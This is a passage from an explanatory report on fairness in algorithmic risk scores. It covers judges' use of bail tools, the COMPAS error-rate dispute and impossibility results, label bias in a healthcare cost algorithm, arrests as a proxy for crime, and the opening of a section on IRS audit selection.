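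Laboratory participants, who have no professional habits to fall back on, don't defer much either. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. Green and Chen (2019) found that advice made people more accurate, but they still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone, so they would have done better by deferring more.

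So judges take some notice of the scores but don't defer to them blindly, at least with the tools and in the courts studied so far. Another study of Kentucky helps to explain when they take notice.

The state has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides? How algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*. In June 2011, the system began explicitly recommending that judges not set money bail for defendants whose scores fell below a cut-off. Albright compared cases on either side of the cut-off, before and after that date. If judges became more lenient below the cut-off but not above it, the recommendation is the likely cause, because the scores were already in use.

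The recommendations increased lenient bail by 50%, even though the courts already had the scores. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation shields judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to it, while one who went against it takes the blame alone.

For an elected or publicly criticised judge, avoiding blame is part of b, the benefit of acting rightly in the threshold formula. Suppose b = 4 and c = 1. If a recommendation to release reduces the blame a judge could face enough to halve b, the threshold rises from 20% to a third, and the judge releases more people without changing any estimate of risk. On this account, what the system recommends, and for whom, can matter more than how well it predicts. A system that only recommended harsher treatment would presumably protect judges from blame for being harsher instead.

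### Does human review correct bias?

Judges are kept in charge in the hope that they will catch the tool's mistakes, including any that fall unfairly on one group, and many legal rules on oversight are based on the same hope. This works only if judges override the tool in the right cases. In Kentucky, Albright found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

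Suppose the system recommends no money bail for 100 Black and 100 white defendants with identical scores, and judges set it anyway for 40 of the Black defendants and 30 of the white defendants. The recommendation was the same for everyone, so the judges' overrides created the whole gap rather than correcting one in the tool's advice. The gap could still be smaller than it was without the tool. If judges had previously set money bail for 70 and 55, it has narrowed from 15 to 10. Finding out whether Black defendants would be better off with no tool at all requires comparing these decisions with how the same judges decided before.

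Virginia's judges showed a similar pattern at sentencing. In Stevenson and Doleac's study, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise it, age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when a judge would depart from the tool's advice. The first three were associated with lighter sentences, while Black defendants received longer ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suspect bias against an out-group, but the judges may also have been responding to facts about the cases that are missing from the data. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) had warned in an earlier brief on Kentucky and Virginia that the effects of these tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

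The evidence on race is mixed. In Dane County, the printout had no measurable effect on racial fairness. Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles and found little sign that the effects of risk assessment differed by race or ethnicity, though they also said that few of the studies were good. In Green and Chen's experiment, the algorithm's advice reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but people responded to it differently for Black and white defendants who were high-risk.

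Some judges have good reasons to override the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied 62 judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could reject it. Judges got cases largely at random, as in the New York study, so the researchers could compare them with one another and with the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better.

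To find out what the better judges knew, the researchers collected case-report details that the algorithm did not use, including homelessness, an out-of-state address, aggravating circumstances and the advice of a pretrial officer. When they trained models to predict each group's decisions, adding these details improved the predictions for the better judges and worsened them for the others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the better judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will miss court or reoffend.

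An out-of-state address seems like it should matter, and a judge who jails someone because of it probably thinks they have caught something the computer missed. The explanation of what separates judges who override well from those who don't is tentative, because it is based on only 62 judges. But it suggests that letting judges override a tool will not, by itself, do much to correct the tool's errors, because most judges will override it in the wrong cases. A court could get more out of the few who override well by finding out which facts they rely on and recording those facts for everyone.

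## Why can a score be equally reliable for two groups and still err more often against one?

If judges seldom correct a tool's mistakes, it matters which defendants those mistakes affect. In May 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend almost twice as often as white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending in both groups. Both claims were true of the same data. Researchers soon proved that when the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in the other, a score that is equally reliable for both must have different error rates for them unless it predicts perfectly.

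### The dispute over COMPAS

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) opened with two petty thefts in Florida. Brisha Borden, who is Black, was 18 when she and a friend grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter and then dropped them. She had a record of juvenile misdemeanours, and COMPAS gave her an 8. Vernon Prater, who is white, was 41 when he shoplifted $86 worth of tools. He had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and COMPAS gave him a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, while Prater was serving eight years for a warehouse burglary.

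Two cases can't establish a pattern, and age probably explains much of the difference between these scores, since COMPAS rates young people as much riskier. Stronger evidence comes from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which matched the scores of people booked in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 to court and jail records and checked who had a new arrest within two years. It counted any score of 5 or more as a flag.

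| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest, a false positive rate of 45%, compared with 23% for white defendants. It erred on the lenient side more often with white defendants, failing to flag 48% of those who did have a new arrest, compared with a false negative rate of 28% for Black defendants.

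Northpointe instead compared the defendants whom COMPAS had flagged. Among them, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value, or PPV. Because the two figures are close, a judge could interpret a flag in nearly the same way for either group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) examined each score separately and found COMPAS roughly calibrated by race. It was not calibrated by sex. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men, so a judge who interpreted the scores in the same way for both would overestimate the risk from women.

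ProPublica answered that the tool looked very different to the defendants it misclassified. A judge who sees a high-risk flag wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, which is the positive predictive value (PPV). A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely they are to be flagged anyway, which is the false positive rate.

Raising the threshold above 5, which some critics considered too low, doesn't remove the gap. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged. Differences in criminal records explain part of the gap. Chouldechova found that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and 1.7 times as high after she allowed for age, sex, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a misdemeanour.

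### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova showed that a simple equation ties these measures together. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that p × N of them have the outcome. The tool flags all of these except the false negatives, which gives

true positives = (1 − FNR) × p × N

where FNR is the false negative rate. The PPV fixes how many false positives come with them. If 60% of flags are right, every 60 true positives bring 40 false ones, so

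false positives = true positives × (1 − PPV) / PPV.

The false positive rate (FPR) is this number divided by the (1 − p) × N people who do not have the outcome. N cancels, leaving

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

This is bookkeeping, and it holds for any table of flags and outcomes, whoever or whatever did the flagging. If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Here are two invented groups of 1,000, each with a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 40%:

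| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| True positives | 300 | 180 |
| False positives | 200 | 120 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The higher base rate raises the first group's false positive rate in two ways. More true positives come with more false positives, and those false positives are spread over fewer people who would have stayed out of trouble.

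In Broward County, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Putting the white base rate into the equation for Black defendants, and changing nothing else, lowers their false positive rate from 45% to 27%, close to the white rate of 23%. In the equation, the difference in base rates therefore accounts for most of the gap that ProPublica found. This estimate is rough because a real change in the base rate would probably change the false negative rate too.

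Under the equation, a designer can choose which measure differs between groups. One option is to keep PPV and one error rate equal and let the other error rate differ. Another is to equalise both error rates and let PPV differ, so that flags are correct more often for one group than for another. The first option can make the other error rate very high. Chouldechova calculated that giving Black defendants the same PPV and false positive rate as white defendants would have meant failing to flag about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

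### The impossibility theorem

Chouldechova's identity applies to yes-or-no flags, so one might hope to escape it by giving judges the probabilities themselves. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this doesn't work. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- Among people who do not have the outcome, the average score is the same in both groups.
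- Among people who do have the outcome, the average score is the same in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The proof is short. If 100 people have a calibrated score of 30%, then 30 of them have the outcome, and their scores also add up to 30. Adding up over all the scores, the average score in a group must equal its base rate p. Now let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. The group's average is p × y + (1 − p) × x, and setting this equal to p gives

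x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

If y is the average score of people who will reoffend and x is the average score of people who won't, then x equals 1 − y in a group with a base rate of 50%, and three-sevenths of 1 − y in a group with a base rate of 30%. If y is 70% in both groups, x must be 30% in the first group and about 13% in the second. Both averages can match across the groups only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means that everyone who will reoffend gets a score of 100% and everyone who won't gets 0%.

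If the two groups have equal base rates, the two equations become the same and the conflict disappears. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that some score will meet the conditions, and that score may be useless, such as one that gives everyone the base rate.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Pretrial tools have AUCs of around 0.7, which is far from perfect.

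The proof applies to risk estimates from any source, including a judge's private ones. Getting rid of the algorithm would therefore leave the conflict in place and make it harder to see, since judges don't write their probabilities down.

### One threshold, two mixes of risk

Unequal error rates don't prove that a court holds one group to a harsher standard. Suppose a court detains everyone whose risk is above 40%. Its estimates are exactly right, and each person's risk is either 20% or 60%. The first group has 500 people at each level. The second has 800 people at 20% and 200 at 60%.

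In the first group, the court detains 500 people, including 200 of the 600 who would have stayed out of trouble, so the false positive rate is 33%. In the second group, it detains 200 people, including 80 of the 720 who would have stayed out of trouble, so the rate is 11%. The false negative rates are 25% in the first group and 57% in the second. This pattern is much like the one in Broward County, even though the court treated people with the same risk in the same way.

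Economists call this problem infra-marginality. A court's standard shows in how it treats people close to the threshold. An error rate averages over everyone, so it also depends heavily on how many people are far from the threshold on either side. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that this can make the false positive rate a poor guide to how well a group is doing. Suppose police start arresting people in the first group for minor drug offences, which adds 400 defendants with a risk of 20%. The court releases them all, and 320 of them stay out of trouble. The false positive rate drops from 33% to 22%, although nobody is better off and 400 more people have been arrested.

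Equal false positive rates can also hide unequal treatment. If the court in the original example also detained 200 of the low-risk people in the second group, that group's false positive rate would rise to 33%, the same as the first group's. The court would look fair by that measure, even though it was jailing low-risk people in the second group while releasing people with the same risk in the first.

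A score can predict about equally well for two groups and still have a higher false positive rate for one of them. Corbett-Davies and Goel built their own model of violent rearrest from the Broward data. Its AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, but its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants.

The problem is older than COMPAS and affects other tests for discrimination. Minority borrowers can repay their loans more often than white borrowers even when a lender holds both groups to the same standard, if more of the minority applicants are very safe. A higher repayment rate therefore doesn't prove that the lender demanded more of them. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that such comparisons could mislead in practice.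 The paper's alternative test estimates the threshold applied to each group together with the mix of risk within it.

None of this proves COMPAS fair, because decisions based on a calibrated score and a single threshold can still be discriminatory. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants and scores everyone by postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each area default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated by race. The bank can then refuse creditworthy Black applicants because they live in areas with many defaults, much as American lenders once did through the illegal practice of redlining. Northpointe's defence shows that a flag carried similar information about both groups, but leaves open whether the company used the right information to produce it.

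### Can the base rates be trusted?

The equations hold for any base rates, accurate or not, and the Broward figures contain at least one clear mistake. ProPublica dropped people with no new arrest if it lacked two full years of records on them, but kept people with a new arrest however short their records were. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), this inflated the overall base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

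The correction barely changes the error rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome, but it does change PPV. If the error rates stay the same, Chouldechova's identity implies that overall PPV falls from 61% to about 52%. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but COMPAS's flags were less reliable than either side had said.

A harder problem is that the data record arrests, while the court cares about offences. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending surely did. Suppose that half of each group reoffends, but police catch 80% of reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other. The recorded base rates will be 40% and 25%. A score could predict arrests accurately for both groups and still show a difference in dangerousness that doesn't exist,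 and the unequal false positive rates would result from the policing.

Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that arrests only approximate offending, but they think the groups in Broward County did differ in risk. Police rearrested 21% of Black defendants for violent offences, compared with 12% of white defendants, and researchers generally believe that arrests for violence are less skewed than arrests for minor crimes. Corbett-Davies and Goel also argue that past discrimination may have caused the difference without making today's estimates of risk wrong. That seems right, but it remains uncertain how much of the measured gap reflects a difference in offending, and the COMPAS data can't settle it.

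### Defendants who would have behaved the same way

Selective labels could distort the comparison too, since the people whom judges release may not be typical of their group. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, addressed this problem with 595,186 cases from New York City. They trained a model much like the one in the New York bail study, without race as an input, and set its threshold so that it recommended release for 73% of defendants, the share that judges had released. They then estimated how it treated Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential, meaning that both would miss court or be arrested again if released, or that neither would.

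As in the bail study, the method relies on the near-random assignment of cases to judges, in this case 268 of them, some more lenient than others. In an invented example, judges who release 70% of Black defendants see misconduct from 36% of those released. The figure is 38% for judges who release 80%, and 40% for judges who release 90%. Extending the line to an imaginary judge who releases everybody gives a base rate of 42%. Arnold and colleagues did this for each race and estimated the true base rates at about 35% for white defendants and 44% for Black defendants. They used the same method to estimate how many people released under the model would miss court or offend.

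The model recommended release about 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This difference, which Arnold and colleagues call unwarranted, made up 77% of the total gap of 10.4 points in the model's recommendations. A simpler model with inputs like the PSA's had a similar unwarranted difference, 6.7 points of a total gap of 9.1.

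The gap came mostly from defendants who would have missed court or offended if released. The estimates imply that the model would have released about 65% of the white defendants in this group but only 49% of the Black ones. Among defendants who would have behaved well, it would have released roughly 85% of the white ones and 83% of the Black ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The New York model's main inequality was therefore its leniency towards white defendants in the first group. ProPublica's best-known complaint, that people who stay out of trouble are needlessly flagged, applies much less to this model.

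"Unwarranted" also covers more than it may seem to. In the invented court with two levels of risk, the same calculation would count about 26 points of the 30-point gap in detention rates (85%) as unwarranted, even though the court's estimates were exact and it used one threshold for everyone. Arnold and colleagues say that their measure includes disparities that arise from accurate prediction, so the 77% figure doesn't show that the model held Black defendants to a harsher standard. It does show that the unequal errors are not just a product of selective labels, and ignoring those labels would have lowered the estimate by only 1.2 points.

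Some of the inequality may still be avoidable. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, trace it to inputs that differ systematically between people who would behave the same way. For example, two people who would both come to court may have different arrest records because police patrol one of their neighbourhoods more heavily. When Arnold and colleagues measured and removed such differences, the resulting algorithms no longer had the disparity and predicted more accurately. They attribute the gain in accuracy to correcting for selective labels, so it isn't evidence that disparities can generally be removed without losing accuracy.

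### A gap among low-risk defendants

COMPAS was only approximately equally reliable for Black and white defendants. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) followed 8,690 Broward defendants from release until a new arrest, a return to custody for another reason, or the end of the records in 2016. It compared Black and white defendants within each of COMPAS's three risk categories.

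In the low-risk category, police rearrested Black defendants sooner and more often than white defendants (492 of 2,179, compared with 409 of 2,362). The gap was 6.5 percentage points at its widest and became statistically detectable 270 days after release. The groups may have differed before then, with too few arrests to reveal it, which is a good reason to distrust any study that follows people for only six months.

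The gap remained when Han and colleagues compared people with identical scores, and when they controlled for the other facts on record about the defendants and their charges. They found no gap in the medium and high categories, though the high category had only 396 white defendants, so they could have missed a modest difference. ProPublica's table contains a similar gap, which got much less attention. Among defendants whom COMPAS did not flag, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants were arrested again.

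This means that at the low end of the scale, COMPAS understated, rather than exaggerated, the risk of arrest for Black defendants relative to white defendants. Han and colleagues suggest that Black defendants may have had less access to stable housing, work and support after release, in which case more help for people with low scores might prevent some offences. They also mention that police may have watched Black defendants more closely. If so, the extra arrests are weak evidence of more offending, and COMPAS may have ranked these people more fairly than it appears from the arrest records.

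## What goes wrong when the algorithm predicts the wrong thing?

Arrests record crime unevenly, so the extra arrests among low-scoring Black defendants in Broward County are hard to interpret. This problem is called label bias ("label" is another word for target). It occurs when the target misrecords the true outcome more for one group than for another, and it can make a tool unfair even if the tool predicts the target perfectly. The best-documented case comes from American healthcare, where a widely used program predicted patients' medical costs to identify those who needed extra care.

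### A perfect prediction of the wrong outcome

A hospital that wants to find its sickest patients has no complete record of how ill everyone is. It does have their medical bills, which are usually larger for sicker people, so a developer trains a model to predict the bills instead. If bills understated everyone's illness by a quarter, the sickest patients would still have the highest predictions. Predicting bills becomes a problem when they understate illness more for one group than for another.

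Suppose patients in group A have medical bills of $2,000 a year for each chronic condition. Patients in group B find it harder to see a doctor, so their bills are only $1,500 per condition. The hospital offers extra care to anyone with a predicted annual bill of at least $6,000. A patient in group A qualifies with three conditions, while a patient in group B needs four.

Now suppose the model predicts every bill exactly. Its scores are then calibrated for both groups, and its false positive and false negative rates are zero for both. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out, because it makes an exception for perfect prediction. A hospital that checked calibration and error rates against the bills would find nothing wrong, but patients in group B with three conditions would still miss out on care that equally sick patients in group A receive.

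### The care-management algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this fault in a commercial tool that health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

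The tool used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The tool treated Black and white patients about equally when judged by costs. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score. These measurements are a useful check on the count of conditions, which depends on doctors having made the diagnoses.

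The scores didn't match how sick patients were because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Comparing average spending alone would have hidden this gap, since Black patients cost more overall ($8,442 against $7,540) but were also much sicker. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending at a given level of illness, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients. They can't tell from their data how much each one contributes.

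To estimate how many Black patients the tool was leaving out, researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th-percentile cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real tool could be expected to produce that result, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model can't know in advance. The simulation also never gave a place to a sicker white patient below the cut-off.

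The researchers got a more realistic estimate by training three models in the same way on different targets. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
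| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the model's target from costs to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the patients it ranked as highest-risk. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, so a developer who compared the two versions by how well they predicted costs would have chosen the one trained on costs. That was the industry's usual test. The Society of Actuaries, for example, evaluated ten leading tools by how accurately they predicted costs.

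Doctors made the final decision about many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the group 18.3% Black, a difference that could easily be chance, while choosing those with the most predicted conditions would have made it 26.9% Black.

The developer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found that, at the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The developer and Obermeyer and colleagues tried a new target that combined health with cost, keeping the same inputs and training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The test used existing records, and the article describes putting the change into use as a goal.

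### Later checks for the same fault

The hospital's records are private, so Obermeyer and colleagues released a synthetic dataset with similar statistical patterns. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it to examine the fault more closely in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and compared it with the recorded number. The averages were almost identical, at 1.35 predicted and 1.36 recorded.

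The score made large errors in both directions, which that average does not show. The researchers sorted patients with similar predictors of illness into five groups. In the group with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, which held about a third of the records, the score predicted 0.78 too few conditions per patient. In the four healthier groups, it predicted too many.

The score disadvantaged Black patients in two ways. First, it underestimated everyone's illness in one group of records, and that group contained 49% of Black patients' records and 33% of white patients'. Second, within that group, it underestimated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions more than white patients'. A hospital could reduce the first problem by predicting better for very sick people of any race, but that alone would not remove the second.

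Modenesi and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in their target. The model trained to predict costs underestimated Black patients' conditions by about 0.6 more than white patients'. In the model trained to predict illness, the difference fell to 0.13. The cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which a check on race alone would have missed. The illness model showed no such gap between women and men. These results come from the synthetic data and may not hold for the real patients.

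Another method is meant to catch a bad target early by comparing how easily a model learns from each group's data. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), this measure differed sharply between high-risk Black and white patients when the target was total costs, but not when it was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, the groups differed on every target, so a target that works well for high-risk patients may not work for everyone.

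Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) found in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that removing information can help when a developer has only cost records to train on. They trained two models to predict costs from the same synthetic data, one using all 150 inputs and the other using 128, which excluded past spending and demographic traits. The smaller model found more patients with at least three chronic diseases at every programme size, and it also selected more Black patients. Among equally sick people, past spending partly reflects access to care, so a model that uses it will favour people who already receive a lot of care.

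These studies offer better ways to detect and reduce label bias in health tools. They don't show how many commercial products still predict costs.

### How policing gets into a risk score

Courts have no record of offending comparable to the diagnoses and blood tests available to hospitals. Mayson (2019) writes in *Bias In, Bias Out* that developers train their tools on arrests because they don't know who committed the crimes. Using convictions instead would remove some mistaken arrests, but a conviction usually begins with an arrest and also depends on decisions by prosecutors and courts.

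Most tools also count an arrest for any offence, however minor. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that violent crime is the outcome that matters, and that COMPAS's estimate of the risk of any new arrest can overstate or understate the risk of violent crime. Mayson notes that Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black people for it much more often. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that many tools still include drug arrests in the outcome they predict. Such tools will tend to overstate the danger from Black defendants.

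Policing affects an algorithm's inputs as well as the outcome it predicts. In a hypothetical example, two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 people, of whom 500 commit one offence every year and 500 commit none. Police catch 80% of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and 20% in the second. The table covers the people who were not arrested last year.

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
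| No arrest last year | 600 | 900 |
| Will offend this year | 100 (17%) | 400 (44%) |
| Will be arrested this year | 80 (13%) | 80 (9%) |

A clean record is better evidence of good behaviour in the first neighbourhood, where police would probably have caught an offender. Its residents with clean records are therefore less likely to offend than those in the second neighbourhood, but more likely to be arrested. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input will predict arrests more accurately, but will wrongly rank the first group as more likely to offend. Without that input, the model would give everyone with a clean record the same risk of about 11%.

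Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turned this into a general condition. A developer should leave out an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, a higher value goes with a higher recorded outcome but a lower true outcome, or the reverse. The proof assumes that predictions change linearly with the input.

The researchers also tested the idea on 25,918 real felony cases, but they had to simulate the offending. Leaving out the area where someone was arrested gave better predictions of crime if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than similar people elsewhere, while including it gave better predictions if they were sufficiently more likely to offend. Whether to include the area therefore depends on an assumption about offending that arrest records can't test.

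### Are missed court dates a better target?

Predicting missed court dates instead of arrests avoids much of this problem. The court records whether a released defendant came to a hearing, and that record doesn't depend on how many officers patrol the defendant's street. Selective labels are still a problem, because no one can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

Missed appearances are an imperfect target too. Mayson notes that jurisdictions define them differently, so a model trained in one place may predict something slightly different from what another court records. Defendants with more hearings also have more chances to miss one.

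Judges may worry about defendants who flee, but many defendants say they missed court because of transport problems, according to Chohlas-Wood and colleagues. A model can therefore predict missed court dates accurately but predict flight poorly. This hardly matters if the court uses the score to offer rides, because people without transport are the ones it wants to find. But if the court uses the score to detain people, it may jail some of them because they lack transport.

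### Do arrests for violence track violent crime?

Researchers who distrust arrest data often still trust it for violent crime, because the racial mix of people arrested roughly matches the mix of offenders that victims report, and because police have less discretion over a serious assault than over a minor drug offence. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, using almost 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white.

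A smaller share of offences by Black offenders than by white offenders led to arrest, which is the opposite of what we would expect if police pursued Black offenders more aggressively. Police made an arrest in 36% of robberies by white offenders and 19% of robberies by Black offenders. For aggravated assault, the figures were 62% and 44%. The gaps were small for murder (73% and 67%) and rape (27% and 25%).

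Much of the difference came from where the offences happened. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville, they made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, the arrest rates for Black and white offenders were similar. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. They can't separate the two explanations with their data.

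This is good evidence against the claim that arrests for violence generally exaggerate Black offending. It makes it more plausible that the higher rate of violent rearrest among Black defendants in Broward County reflects a real difference, though Florida was not one of the 16 states. But the evidence leaves out unreported crimes and doesn't show which arrests were wrongful. Fogliato and colleagues also cite a study by Lantz and Wenger, which found that when Black and white people committed a crime together, the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. Comparisons across separate incidents may therefore miss some unequal treatment.

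The same figures also weaken the case for using violent arrests as the outcome to predict. Someone who commits an assault in Memphis is about half as likely to be arrested as someone who commits one in Nashville, so a tool trained on data from both cities could underestimate the danger from people in Memphis. Only about a quarter of the recorded rapes led to an arrest, so a low predicted chance of rearrest is weak evidence that a sex offender won't reoffend. The claim that policing exaggerates the risk from Black defendants is well supported for drug offences and much weaker for violence, but arrests don't reliably measure either kind of crime.

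### How to test a target

A designer should start with the decision the score will inform and ask what information would most help in making it. For a care programme, that is probably which patients would benefit most from extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume the neediest patients will benefit most, so even a perfect measure of illness might not be the right target.

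The designer needs to find out who creates the record and whether two people with the same need could have different entries. A medical bill exists only if someone got treatment, and an arrest record only if police acted. Diagnoses have a milder version of this problem. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that poor care and barriers to access leave some illnesses undiagnosed. Few studies of court tools examine how records are created closely, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi complain that validation research often neglects how outcomes are recorded.

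The most convincing test uses a second measure that comes from a different process, such as blood tests when the target is cost. The designer checks whether people from different groups who have the same score also do equally well on the second measure. If this measure is too expensive to collect for everyone, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting it for a small sample, which may be enough to choose between models even if it is too small to train one.

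It also helps to train models on several reasonable targets and compare the people they select. If the lists differ greatly, as they did for costs and chronic conditions, choosing the target is a policy decision, and someone with authority over the programme should make it. A tax agency, for example, has to choose between predicting whether a return contains an error and predicting how much tax is missing.

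*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) adds a test of whether a score predicts its intended outcome better than it predicts a trait such as race. The method first adjusts the score to predict each outcome as well as it can. A law school model trained to predict first-year grades failed this test, with an AUC of 0.63 for grades and 0.89 for whether the student was white.

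COMPAS did not pass either. Its AUC was 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. The formal test couldn't establish that it predicted rearrest better than it predicted age or race, though the result for race was only just short of passing. Coston treats such a result as inconclusive, not as proof of a fault. Passing would not have shown that COMPAS predicts crime well, because a score can predict rearrest better than it predicts race even if rearrest is a poor measure of crime.

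### When nobody can observe the true outcome

There may be no good second measure of individual offending. Victim surveys can show the racial mix of offenders, but not which released defendants committed crimes that police never solved. Researchers can simulate offending under a range of assumptions, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did, and see whether the same model does best under all of them. If the best model changes with the assumptions, the simulations can't show which assumption is true.

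A developer could instead lower Black defendants' scores to offset heavier policing, but Mayson objects that nobody can know how large the correction should be without knowing the true offending rates. A correction based on marijuana arrests would be far too large for robbery, where the data from the 16 states suggest the opposite pattern. Mayson concludes that if the available data can't fairly represent serious crime, the state has no basis for predicting it, and shouldn't substitute "any arrest" just because that is easier to measure.

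This argument applies to judges as well as algorithms, because the arrest records judges read come from the same policing. In Mayson's view, a court that can't measure a risk without racial distortion shouldn't detain people because of that risk, whether a judge or an algorithm makes the prediction.

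## Why does race-blind audit selection fall more heavily on Black taxpayers?

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some people at random every year to see what they really owed, whereas courts can't find out which released defendants committed crimes that police never solved. These random audits help to explain why the IRS, which doesn't record taxpayers' race, audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else for tax year 2014. Most of the gap came from audits of people who claim a tax credit for low-paid workers, and much of it came from the agency's choice of which errors to look for on their returns.

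### How the IRS chooses a return

Americans work out their own tax and report it on a return. The IRS audited about 0.5% of returns for 2014 and chose roughly 2% of those at random for research. It chose nearly all the others because something suggested an error. The details are confidential, but some audit programmes apply simple rules, some rely on examiners who read the returns, and some rank returns by a risk score. The agency has used statistical models to help choose returns since the 1970s, according to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022).

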